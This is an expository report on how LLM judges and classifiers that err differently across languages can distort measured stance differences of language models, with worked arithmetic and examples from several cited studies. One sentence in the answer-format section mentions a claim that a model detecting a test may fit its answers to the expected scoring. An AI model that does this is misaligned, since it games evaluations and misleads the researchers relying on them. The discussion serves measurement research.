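# Language-dependent error in automated stance scoring of language models

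## From a prompt to a reported language difference

In automated stance scoring, one computer system labels the positions that another expresses. Researchers use it on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, because a single study can collect more answers than a team could read. The *evaluated model* is the model whose behaviour the study measures. The *stance* of an answer is the position it expresses towards an issue or a request, and declining to take a position also counts as a stance. The *scorer* is the system that assigns the labels. A scorer that is itself a language model following written instructions is usually called an *LLM judge*.

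Some of these studies compare languages. Suppose one reports that a model supports a rent cap in 59% of its English answers and 52% of its German ones. The seven-point difference may come from the model, as most readers will assume, or from the scorer. A scorer that errs more often in German than in English, or errs in a different direction, can produce this difference even when the model behaves identically in both languages.

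### The measurement chain

Researchers calculate a reported language difference in five steps: they write and translate the prompts, collect the evaluated model's answers, have the scorer label each answer, turn the labels into one number per language, and subtract one language's number from another's. An invented answer about rent caps can illustrate all five steps.

The English prompt is "Write a short blog post about a cap on rents", which a translator renders in German as "Schreib einen kurzen Blogbeitrag über eine Mietobergrenze". Real studies use many more prompts. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.49 million English prompts, made by inserting 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, into 3,916 templates taken from real user requests. It leaves other languages to future work, and *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and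 Röttger, 2026) has since adapted the method to English and Chinese.

The model then writes a post in each language. In English it writes that a cap protects tenants from sudden increases and keeps neighbourhoods mixed, and it closes with one line conceding that landlords may build less. In German it makes the same points, and the concession opens with "allerdings" ("admittedly").

The scorer labels the English post "mostly pro" and the German post "neutral". Two German speakers would both have labeled the German post "mostly pro".

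To turn the labels into a number, this study counts "only pro" and "mostly pro" together as support, so the English post adds one to the tally and the German post adds nothing. A study can also average the labels on a scale from 1 to 5, which has no place for a refusal. A model that supports the cap in 54 of 100 answers and refuses 10 times has a support rate of 54% if refusals stay in the denominator and 60% if they are dropped. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) labels answers as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated, drops the unrelated ones, and subtracts the share that disagrees from the share that agrees. If a model refuses or gives unrelated answers more often in one language, the way a study counts those answers can by itself change the reported difference between languages.

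The last step is to compute the *language difference*, which is the rate of a label in one language minus its rate in the other, here 59 minus 52. A *true* rate is calculated from reference labels, normally careful human ones, and a *measured* rate from the scorer's labels.

### Why the answers are free text

Multiple choice would avoid most of this, because code can count the letters a model prints, but people rarely talk to chatbots that way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with no neutral option. Of twelve earlier studies that gave language models this test, ten used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a usable answer about a quarter of the time. The team then asked two of the models to write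 something that took a clear side, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing the answer format can reverse how models rank on measured bias. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, adds that a list of options looks like a test, and that a model that detects a test may fit its answers to the expected scoring. Chalkidis did not check whether detecting a test changes the answers.

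None of this rules out multiple choice. Both format experiments used small or old models. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave moral stories to eight recent models in six languages and found that judgments from free sentences and from lettered options agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.92. *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the format effect as disputed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) kept the Political Compass Test partly for cost, since the design called for millions of responses. But free text resembles ordinary use, and that seems to me too much to give up in a study of what people in two languages actually read.

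Open-ended answers need a scorer. A blog post can't be matched against a list of option labels, so Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 do the labelling. Short answers need a scorer too, even if it is only a simple rule that counts "yes" as agreement. After "Do you not agree?", a Japanese はい ("yes") confirms that the speaker does not agree, while an English "yes" can mean either agreement or disagreement. Huang and colleagues scored the same replies twice, once with a fixed rule for the opening word and once with an LLM judge for the whole sentence, so any conflict between the two came from the scoring. Where both methods gave a clear verdict, they conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

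### The six labels of IssueBench

The labels on the rent posts come from the IssueBench scale, which has five steps and a separate label for refusals. The examples are invented.

- **1, only pro:** "Rent caps keep people in their homes."
- **2, mostly pro:** "Rent caps keep people in their homes, though some landlords may build less."
- **3, neutral:** "Rent caps help sitting tenants and make new flats scarcer."
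- **4, mostly con:** "Rent caps choke off building, even if they help some tenants for a while."
- **5, only con:** "Rent caps choke off building."
- **Refusal:** "I'm sorry, I can't write about this."

The scorer's instructions, which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) printed in the preprint of *IssueBench*, draw the borders strictly. A single mention of a drawback rules out "only pro". "Mostly" means that roughly 90% of the text leans one way. "Neutral" covers plain description as well as a balance of pros and cons, and any clear tendency rules it out. (The printed instructions contain a slip: the passage on "mostly con" ends by calling its example a core case of "2".)

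For the rent posts, the result depends on the border between "mostly pro" and "neutral". The scorer has to judge how heavily a closing "allerdings" weighs against three friendly sentences. That depends on German usage, and a scorer can get it wrong in German while handling the English equivalent well. Studies in other languages have nevertheless used IssueBench's scoring method. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses a similar prompt and the same scorer model, and cites IssueBench's human validation, which covered English answers.

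### Counting the scorer's errors

To find out how often a scorer errs, human raters label some of the answers it has labelled. These answers form a *calibration sample*. Here are 200 invented German answers, with the six labels merged into two.

| | Truly supports | Truly does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer: supports** | 96 | 8 | 104 |
| **Scorer: does not** | 24 | 72 | 96 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

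All the basic measures come from these counts.

- *Prevalence* is the true share of answers with the label: 120/200, or 60%. The measured rate is 104/200, or 52%, so the *signed error* (measured minus true) is −8 points.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supporting answers that the scorer labels as such: 96/120 = 0.80.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly non-supporting answers from which the scorer withholds the label: 72/80 = 0.90.
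- *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.70. A scorer no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all answers labelled correctly: 168/200 = 0.84.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the scorer's "supports" labels that are right (96/104). Here it is 0.86. *Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores of all the labels.
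- A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With only 120 supporting answers to go on, the interval for the sensitivity runs from about 0.73 to 0.87.

Papers tend to report accuracy and F1, which are hard to compare across languages because they depend on prevalence. If only 20% of the answers support the cap, the same scorer's accuracy rises to 0.88 and its F1 falls to 0.73, while J stays at 0.70. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for LLM judges partly for this reason.

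Suppose that in English the same scorer has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 each, and that the model truly supports the cap in 60% of its English answers, as in German. The measured English rate is then 59%. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the scorer's different error rates in the two languages, and the next section generalises the arithmetic. With 5,000 independent answers per language and these rates, the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 9 points, which excludes zero. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which answers the study collected, so collecting more would narrow it around seven points rather than the true difference of zero.

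The IssueBench scorer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 0.77 on 500 human-labelled English answers. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised this to 0.88, and the scorer almost never mistook a pro stance for a con stance or the reverse. A support rate that merges the two pro labels is therefore unaffected by the scorer's most common error, confusing "only" with "mostly", but the kind of error made on the German rent post can still distort it.

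Human raters also disagree, and three statistics measure how much. *Cohen's kappa* measures the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce; Faulborn and colleagues report 0.68 for two people labelling 264 answers. *Fleiss' kappa* measures chance-corrected agreement among two or more raters who use the same unordered labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, with ordered or unordered labels, and with missing data. In IssueBench it was 0.97.

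### What a measured difference can contain

The seven-point difference has three possible causes. The evaluated model may actually take a different position in German. The German prompt may ask for something different from the English one. Or the scorer's error rates may differ between the languages, which statisticians call *differential misclassification*.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, broke down a language gap in this way for mathematics, where having an answer key makes the analysis easier. On a standard set of 250 school problems, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. French lost about ten points because the code that extracted the final number did not handle French number formats, in which 2.000 means two thousand. Correcting faulty questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points and the English score by 2.0. The remaining gap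 was 1.2 points, or three problems, so very little of the original 17.6-point gap was due to how well the model reasons in French.

Stance questions have no answer key, so a faulty prompt can be mistaken for a faulty scorer. In the German version of the same problem set, a question about how many girls are *not* in the scouts had lost its "not". If the same thing happened to the proposition "The state should not cap rents", a model that favours caps would disagree in English and agree in German. The scorer would label both answers correctly, and the results would show a complete reversal between the languages. Anyone who checked the German answer against the English proposition would blame the scorer.

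A bilingual reader can catch a mistranslation more easily than an accurate translation that carries different associations. If the translator of the rent prompt had chosen "Mietendeckel", the everyday German word, no reader would have objected. But it is also the name of a Berlin law that Germany's constitutional court struck down in 2021, and a post about that law may well be less supportive than a post about rent caps in general. Wording matters even within one language. Chalkidis found that template-built prompts and prompts written by a language model gave systematically different stance estimates for the same model, topic and user stance. On translated benchmarks, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, link translation errors to lower accuracy even after accounting for whether the model answered the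 English original correctly. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) treats English cues that remain in a translation as a separate source of shifted scores.

This report is about the scorer's share of the reported language difference, which can be isolated by holding the answers fixed. If human raters and the scorer label the same German post differently, neither the model's behaviour nor the wording of the prompt can explain the disagreement, provided that the raters and the scorer both judged the post on the issue as the German prompt worded it.

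## How scorer errors change a measured language difference

In the rent-cap example, a model supported the cap equally often in English and German, but the scorer's mistakes produced a measured difference of seven points. We can calculate the size and direction of this distortion for any pair of languages from the true rate of the label and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity in each language.

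### The measured rate in one language

The answers that the scorer labels "supports" come from two sources. Some truly support the cap, and the scorer catches a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The rest do not support it, and the scorer mislabels a share of the non-supporting answers equal to one minus its specificity, known as the *false-positive rate*. Adding the two gives

measured rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

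For the German posts this is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.52, the 52% that the study reported.

Subtracting the prevalence from both sides leaves the signed error, *b*. With the *false-negative rate* standing for one minus sensitivity,

b = false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) − false-negative rate × prevalence

False positives raise the measured rate and missed answers lower it. Out of 100 German posts, the scorer wrongly counts 4 and misses 12, so b is −8 points. Out of 100 English posts, it wrongly counts 2 and misses 3, so b is −1 point.

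### Subtracting one language from the other

Each language's measured rate is its true rate plus its own b. It follows that

measured difference − true difference = b in the first language − b in the second

For the rent posts this is −1 − (−8) = 7 points. The identity is exact. A poor scorer can therefore leave a difference intact if its errors add up to the same b in both languages. A scorer that is nearly perfect in one language but mediocre in the other can distort the difference badly.

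Epidemiologists faced the same problem earlier, with diagnoses in place of stance scores and groups of patients in place of languages. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross asked how mistaken diagnoses affect the usual significance tests. He noted that for some diseases clinicians mainly miss real cases, while for others they mistake a similar disease for the real one. According to *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, by Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed that observed proportions can be badly biased and that correcting them requires the rates of both kinds of error. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the identity for language-model studies and credits its general form to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues on misclassification and relative risk.

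### When the error rates are equal

Suppose a model supports some policy in 30% of its English answers and 40% of its Polish ones, and the scorer has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 in both languages. The measured rates are

- English: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 34%
- Polish: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 42%

The scorer's errors shrink a true difference of 10 points to a measured 8, even though its error rates are the same in both languages, because those rates apply to different mixes of answers. In English, 70 of every 100 answers are non-supporting, so the scorer produces 7 false positives and 3 misses, which raises the measured support rate by 4 points. In Polish, only 60 are non-supporting, so it produces 6 false positives and 4 misses, which raises the rate by 2 points.

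For fixed error rates, b falls steadily as prevalence rises, and it crosses zero where prevalence equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. That point is 50% here and 70.5% for a physical-activity questionnaire discussed in the textbook section *Misclassification in two-way tables*. The questionnaire's measured share of people meeting activity guidelines happened to be 70.4%, so correcting for serious misclassification barely changed it.

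Error rates that cancel out in one group do not cancel out in another with a different true share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small language models label tweets. One, Zephyr, put the share of hate speech at 43.0%, the true figure, while missing 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagging 23.9% of the non-hateful ones. Had the true share been 20%, the same error rates would have produced a measured share of about 33%. A researcher who checks only that the scorer gets the overall English rate right therefore learns little about how accurate it will be in a language where the model being scored behaves differently.

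When a scorer has the same error rates in both languages, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.80 in the Polish example. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson found this somewhat reassuring, because the measured difference can never exceed the true one and keeps its direction as long as each error rate stays below 50%. A study with such a scorer may miss a real language difference, but it will show a false one only through sampling chance. Detecting the reduced 8-point difference as reliably as the original 10-point one takes about 60% more answers.

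### When the error rates differ

The comfort disappears once the scorer does worse in one language. Suppose it now has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 in English. In Polish its specificity is also 0.95, but its sensitivity is only 0.70, perhaps because it reads politely hedged support as neutrality. If the model supports the policy in 30% of answers in both languages, the measured rates are

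- English: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32.0%
- Polish: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 24.5%

The study reports a 7.5-point difference that does not exist. If true support in Polish rises to 35%, the model is more supportive in Polish than in English, but the measured Polish rate is 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 27.75%, still below the English 32.0%. The table gives all differences as Polish minus English, in percentage points.

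| Scorer (sensitivity / specificity) | True rates, English and Polish | Measured rates | True difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 in both languages | 30%, 40% | 34%, 42% | +10 | +8 |
| English 0.95 / 0.95, Polish 0.70 / 0.95 | 30%, 30% | 32.0%, 24.5% | 0 | −7.5 |
| English 0.95 / 0.95, Polish 0.70 / 0.95 | 30%, 35% | 32.0%, 27.75% | +5 | −4.25 |

In the last row, b is +2 points in English and −7.25 in Polish. This difference of −9.25 points outweighs the true difference of +5 and reverses the finding. If true support is 30% in English, it would have to exceed 41.5% in Polish for a study using this scorer to report higher support in Polish.

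A paper that validated the scorer on equal numbers of English and Polish answers could still report respectable figures. The scorer labels 95% of the English answers and 86.25% of the Polish ones correctly, so its pooled accuracy is 90.6%. Pooled F1 is 0.85, and even pooled J is 0.77. All of these figures combine the scorer's high sensitivity in English with its low sensitivity in Polish. Accuracy also counts false positives and misses equally, although they move the measured rate in opposite directions.

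Reporting accuracy separately for each language is not enough either, because a scorer can be equally accurate in two languages but make different kinds of errors in each. Suppose a scorer has 90% accuracy in both English and Polish, and the true rate is 50% in both. If all its English errors are false positives and all its Polish errors are false negatives, it measures 60% in English and 40% in Polish, a 20-point difference that comes entirely from the scorer.

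A scorer's accuracy does limit how much its errors can distort a measured language difference. The signed error in a language can't be larger than the share of answers mislabelled there, so with equal numbers of answers per language, the distortion is at most twice the pooled error rate. At 99% accuracy the limit is 2 points, and many reported differences would be too large for scorer error alone to explain. At the 90.6% accuracy of the Polish example the limit is almost 19 points, and few reported differences would be large enough to rule out that explanation.

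Which kind of error matters more depends on how common the label is. The formula for b multiplies the false-positive rate by the share of answers without the label, so for a rare label even a small difference in specificity between languages has a large effect. Suppose the model refuses 4% of requests in both languages and the scorer catches 90% of the refusals, but its specificity is 0.99 in English and 0.96 in Polish. The measured refusal rates are then 4.6% and 7.4%, so the model appears to refuse about 1.6 times as often in Polish. The scorer is still 98.6% accurate in English and 95.8% accurate in Polish. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* found something similar for medical screening, where false-positive rates, and especially the difference between them, caused most of the bias.

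Unequal errors can have causes other than the scorer's skill. *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the example of firefighters, who probably undergo more medical screening than the general population. Doctors may therefore find more of their prostate cancers, which can make firefighting look more dangerous than it is. IARC's general rule is that outcome errors that differ between groups can bias a result in either direction.

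### Several labels and average scores

Most stance scales have more than two labels, and then sensitivity and specificity no longer describe the scorer fully. A *confusion matrix* does. It has one row for each true label, and the row gives the percentage of those answers that the scorer puts under each label. This one is invented:

| True label | Scorer: support | Scorer: neutral | Scorer: oppose |
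|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| **Neutral** | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| **Oppose** | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The measured share of a label is the sum of the true shares, each multiplied by the matching entry in that label's column of the confusion matrix. The signed error for "support" is the share of all answers wrongly scored as "support" minus the share that should have been scored as "support" but were not. Each mislabeled answer adds to one label's count and subtracts from another's, so the signed errors across all labels sum to zero. The contrast identity holds for each label separately, with one confusion matrix per language.

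With several labels, however, a scorer can create a difference even if its confusion matrix is identical in both languages. Suppose the model supports the policy in 40% of answers in each language. In English another 40% are neutral and 20% opposed, and in Polish 20% are neutral and 40% opposed. The matrix above gives a measured support rate of 0.90 × 40 + 0.15 × 40 = 42% in English and 0.90 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 39% in Polish. The rates differ because this scorer sometimes labels neutral answers as support but never does so with opposed ones, and English has more neutral answers. If neutral and opposed are merged into "does not support", the same matrix gives a specificity of 0.90 in English and 0.95 in Polish. Gullen and colleagues were reassured by equal errors, but that reassurance is justified only for two labels, and not in general for more. IARC warns of a related effect when researchers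 sort people into more than two levels of exposure: errors unrelated to the disease can then bias the result either way, and can even reverse a trend across the levels.

A study that reports an average score can use the same matrix. For each true label, the scorer's error is the average score it gives to answers with that label minus the correct score. The signed error of the mean is the sum of these errors, each weighted by the label's true share. The distortion of the language difference is again one language's signed error minus the other's. The net agreement figure of Faulborn and colleagues is such a mean, with agreement scored +1, disagreement −1 and neutrality 0.

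Suppose that in both languages 50% of the answers support the policy (+1), 30% are neutral (0) and 20% oppose it (−1), so the true mean is +0.30. The scorer makes no errors in English, but in Polish it labels a fifth of the supporting answers and a fifth of the opposing ones as neutral. The Polish mean falls to +0.24, and the model looks more moderate in Polish than it is. If the answers instead split 40/20/40, the same errors raise the measured share of neutral answers in Polish from 20% to 36% but leave the mean at its true value of zero, so a comparison of means alone would miss them.

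It can also be affected by errors that don't change a merged rate. Each time the IssueBench scorer confuses "only pro" with "mostly pro", that answer's score on the five-point scale is off by one step.

When a label is excluded from the denominator, errors on that label can also change the measured support rate, even if the scorer labels every supporting answer correctly. In the earlier case of 54 supporting answers and 10 refusals in 100, the true support rate without refusals is 60%. If the scorer mislabels half of the refusals as neutral and makes no other mistake, the measured rate is 54 out of 95, or about 57%.

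Drift towards neutral occurs in practice. All three of Kotte's models underestimated the opposition in a set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. Zephyr's estimate was 27.9%, and Mistral's and Qwen's were both 43.9%, with much of the difference labelled neutral. Rewording the instructions did not fix this, as the best estimate across three models and four prompts was 53.9%. These were seven-billion-parameter models labelling tweets on a single topic, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a current LLM judge would drift. But if a judge drifts like this in one language and less in another, the evaluated model will appear more cautious in the first.

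### A test on prompts instead of languages

Crayton checked how much this matters in a real evaluation. Six language models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. Some prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it, for instance by insisting that the film was real. A set of rules, with an LLM judge for ambiguous cases, scored whether each answer made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The study compares prompts rather than languages, but the same algebra applies.

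The reference labels came from two other language models, not from people. Crayton used Mistral Large 3 as the primary rater and MiniMax M3 as a check. A "true" rate in this study is therefore the rate that a second language model's labels would give.

In a balanced audit of 288 answers, 48 per condition, the scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another, and its signed error ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points. A comparison between those two conditions would have been off by almost 19 points on these answers. But the extreme false-positive rates are based on few cases, 1 error in 38 answers and 7 in 21, and the differences in false-positive rate across the six conditions were not statistically significant.

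A second, paired audit gives stronger evidence. Both raters labeled the answers to the same four follow-up prompts for 300 pairings of a model with a question. By the scorer's labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the prompt expressed confidence in their knowledge than when it neutrally asked them to reconsider. By the primary rater's labels, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), and the second rater's labels gave the same figure. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), so there is stronger evidence for the overstatement than for the difference itself.

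In two other comparisons from the same audit, the measured difference held up better. One shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 but stayed clearly above zero, and the other barely changed, from −16.3 points to −16.7. All three comparisons used the same scorer, so no single judgment of its quality would have fit them all. This suggests that, in a multilingual study, a scorer that preserves the difference between English and German may still distort the difference between English and Polish.

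The lack of human labels limits what these results can show. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of the 1,200 answers, and changing seven of the primary rater's 600 labels for the first comparison would bring the 2.3-point difference to zero. The raters, both language models, may also share mistakes that comparing their labels cannot reveal.

Crayton also found that the scorer's apparent quality depended heavily on which answers were audited. On 550 answers chosen to include many difficult ones, F1 was only 0.669. In the neutral condition, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were right in the difficult sample, compared with 96% in the balanced one. Difficult cases help show how a scorer fails, but the formula for b needs error rates from the kind of answers the study reports on. A team that audits a random sample in English and only the suspicious answers in Polish will conclude that the scorer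 is worse in Polish even if it is not.

A scorer that combines rules with an LLM judge can also introduce a difference if the rules settle a larger share of answers in one condition than in another, even when each part has the same signed error in every condition. This is because the scorer's signed error is the average of the two parts' errors, weighted by how many answers each part handles. This could happen with refusals in multilingual studies, since a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't" will catch many English refusals but leave nearly all the Polish ones to the judge.

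Finally, Crayton tried to correct the 11.3-point difference by solving the measured-rate formula for the true rate, with separate error rates for each condition. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, compared with the primary rater's 7.0. Forty-eight audited answers per condition were far too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

### What happens when researchers swap scorers

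In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the scorer. They began with a simulation of 10,000 patient records. A scorer decides whether each record mentions a side effect, and a researcher then estimates how much a new drug raises the risk. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. The treated and untreated groups can stand for two languages.

| Simulated scorer | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true: 1.0) |
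|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in untreated | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in untreated | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate scorer shrinks the measured difference, as expected when error rates are equal across languages. Of the two more accurate scorers, one shrinks it further and the other inflates it. Their estimates differ by a factor of almost four, although their accuracy differs by only 0.2 percentage points. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate this problem, so the simulation shows that it can occur but not how common it is.

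Their reanalyses of two published studies bear more directly on that question. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Trained people had scored the children's argumentative essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44 in social studies. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays by the same rubric. All eight sets of scores gave a positive effect, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Agreement with the human scores did not predict which model would come closest to the human estimate. The model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a rather modest estimate, while the one with the largest estimate had a correlation of 0.65. All eight estimates fell below the human one, and random scoring noise can also shrink an effect size, so this is weaker evidence for differential errors than it may look.

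The second reanalysis used a study of economic news on Russian state television, in which human coders judged whether each item attributed the news to Russian officials. They found such attributions more often in good news than in bad, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some of the eight language models showed the same pattern, but labels from two others, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, showed the opposite. If a scorer assigns yes-or-no labels with the same error rates for good and bad news, its errors can shrink the difference but can't reverse it, unless the scorer does worse than chance. So if the human labels are roughly right, those two models probably had different error rates on good news than on bad.

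The original labels may not be correct, because they came from crowdworkers and deciding whom a news item implicitly credits is open to interpretation. Pairs of labellers, human or machine, disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the items. But the models can't all be right either, since their labels lead to contradictory findings about the same broadcasts. A researcher who had used only one model would have published one of those findings and could not have detected the problem from the labels alone.

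## Choosing a scorer and the language it works in

Before scoring begins, a team chooses the kind of scorer, decides whether to score the original answers or English translations, writes the instructions, and sets the number of judges that will vote. These choices determine much of the scorer's error, and each can affect some languages more than others.

### Three kinds of scorer

An *entailment classifier* is a small language model that estimates whether one text implies another. To score the rent posts, a team would pair each post with the sentence "The author supports a rent cap" and take the probability that the post implies it. This method needs no labelled stance examples, so researchers call it *zero-shot* classification, and it runs on modest hardware. The drawback is that these classifiers learn from short sentence pairs, which are very different from a post that argues three points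 and concedes a fourth.

Faulborn and colleagues started with a classifier of this kind, BART-Large, which performed poorly on their hand-labelled test answers. One of them then labelled another 1,320 answers, four for each combination of prompt and evaluated model, and the team *fine-tuned* the classifier by continuing its training on them. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on one graphics card. The team discarded answers for which the classifier's confidence was below 0.9, and macro F1 on the remaining answers roughly doubled, to 0.93.

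Even a macro F1 of 0.93 leaves room for a signed error. The published results for each label cover 182 of the 264 test answers, and the precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct the totals:

| Label | Human labels | Classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Agree** | 55 | 51 |
| **Disagree** | 39 | 44 |
| **Neutral** | 46 | 41 |
| **Unrelated** | 42 | 46 |

When unrelated answers are excluded, agreement exceeds disagreement by 11 points under the human labels and by 5 under the classifier's. The study's final index subtracts the result for left-wing statements from that for right-wing ones, so an equal error on both would cancel. In a comparison of support rates between languages, the error cancels only if the classifier is equally biased in each language.

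Fine-tuning also makes the scorer depend on the language of its examples. If all 1,320 are English, the classifier learns how English answers express agreement, and it is unclear how much of that carries over to Polish. Labelling the same number of answers in each of ten languages would require 13,200 labels.

An LLM judge can apply written definitions of six labels to a long post without any training examples, which explains much of its popularity. But its labels depend on the wording and language of the instructions, and they can change when a company updates the model. I still expect a recent LLM judge to be the sensible starting point for a new multilingual study, mainly because few teams can label enough answers in every language to train a classifier.

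### Discarding the uncertain answers

The confidence cutoff removed about a third of Faulborn and colleagues' data. It removed more answers from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, than from the other models. It could also remove more answers in some languages than in others.

Suppose a model supports the rent cap in 60 of 100 answers in both English and German, and the team keeps only the answers that the classifier labels with high confidence. In English, the classifier is confident about 90% of the supporting answers and 90% of the others, so the team keeps 54 and 36, and measured support is 60%. In German, the classifier is less confident about hedged support, so it is confident about only 60% of the supporting answers but still about 90% of the rest. The team keeps 36 of each, and measured support falls to 50%. All the kept labels are correct, so validating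 only those answers would show perfect accuracy in both languages and would not reveal that the ten-point difference is false.

A lower retention rate in German is harmless if the classifier drops supporting and non-supporting answers equally often. A team can estimate the largest possible effect by counting all the discarded answers first as support and then as non-support. In the example, true support then lies between 54% and 64% in English and between 36% and 64% in German, so the team cannot conclude from the data that the languages differ. Removing the cutoff and accepting more mistakes may be better, since human raters can measure errors on answers that stay in the data.

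### Multiplying the label by the confidence

A stance score can also include the classifier's confidence in its label. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave 13 language models the Political Compass Test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. A multilingual entailment classifier assigned each answer one of four labels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The team multiplied the classifier's confidence in that label by 10 for a strong label or 5 for a mild one, and made the score negative for disagreement. A "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.86 therefore scored −8.6.

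Suppose a model gives two answers that strongly agree with a proposition, one in English and one in Balochi. The classifier labels both correctly, but its confidence is 0.90 in English and 0.50 in Balochi, so the scores are 9.0 and 5.0. The model took the same position in both languages, but it looks far more moderate in Balochi because the classifier's confidence was lower. Sensitivity and specificity would not reveal this, since neither label is wrong.

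The formula can reverse the order of two answers. A "strongly agree" at 0.45 scores 4.5, which is less than the 4.75 for an "agree" at 0.95.

The team next converted the scores back into the test's four options and entered these on the test's website. Converting the scores removes small differences but not large ones. If the border between "agree" and "strongly agree" were at 6, the English answer would be entered as "strongly agree" and the Balochi one as "agree".

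Nadeem and colleagues report that GPT models scored as libertarian-left in English but authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. Confidence weighting cannot turn agreement into disagreement on a single proposition, but it can change which side the total falls on. If a model strongly agrees with one authoritarian and one libertarian proposition, the two answers should cancel out. But if the classifier's confidence is 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second, the total leans authoritarian by 4 points. Whether this contributed to the reported shift depends on how confident the classifier was on each kind of proposition in each language.

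The missing neutral label adds to the problem because the classifier has to put a balanced answer on one side or the other, and it may favour different sides in different languages. Nadeem and colleagues warn that the classifier's training data, mostly translated from English, could affect how it handles disagreement and ambiguity in Urdu or Balochi. Their appendix describes the classifier as fine-tuned on translated test items in one place and as zero-shot in another. Native speakers checked the translated propositions, with a kappa of 0.99, but that check did not cover the labels on the answers.

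Using only the winning label's score would remove the artificial moderation. A team that wants to keep the classifier's uncertainty can instead average the scores of all the labels, weighted by confidence. If the classifier gives "strongly agree" 0.50, "agree" 0.45 and "disagree" 0.05, the average is 5 + 2.25 − 0.25 = 7.0, where the original formula gives 5.0. This works only if the confidences are calibrated in every language, so that labels with a confidence of 0.50 are right about half the time.

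### Scoring the original or an English translation

Translating every answer into English lets a team use one English scorer, and staff who speak only English can check its work. This is attractive when the scorer handles the original language badly. But answers written in English skip the translation step, so translation can distort the stance only of answers in other languages, and the language-dependent error then comes from the translator instead of the scorer.

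*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides the best evidence for judging in English. A language model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages and back, and three LLM judges, which see only the English, rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists also rated 300 of these round trips. The correlation between the judges' average and the linguists' average hardly depended on the intermediate language. It was 0.80 for languages with abundant training text, 0.77 for a middle group and 0.78 for languages with very little.

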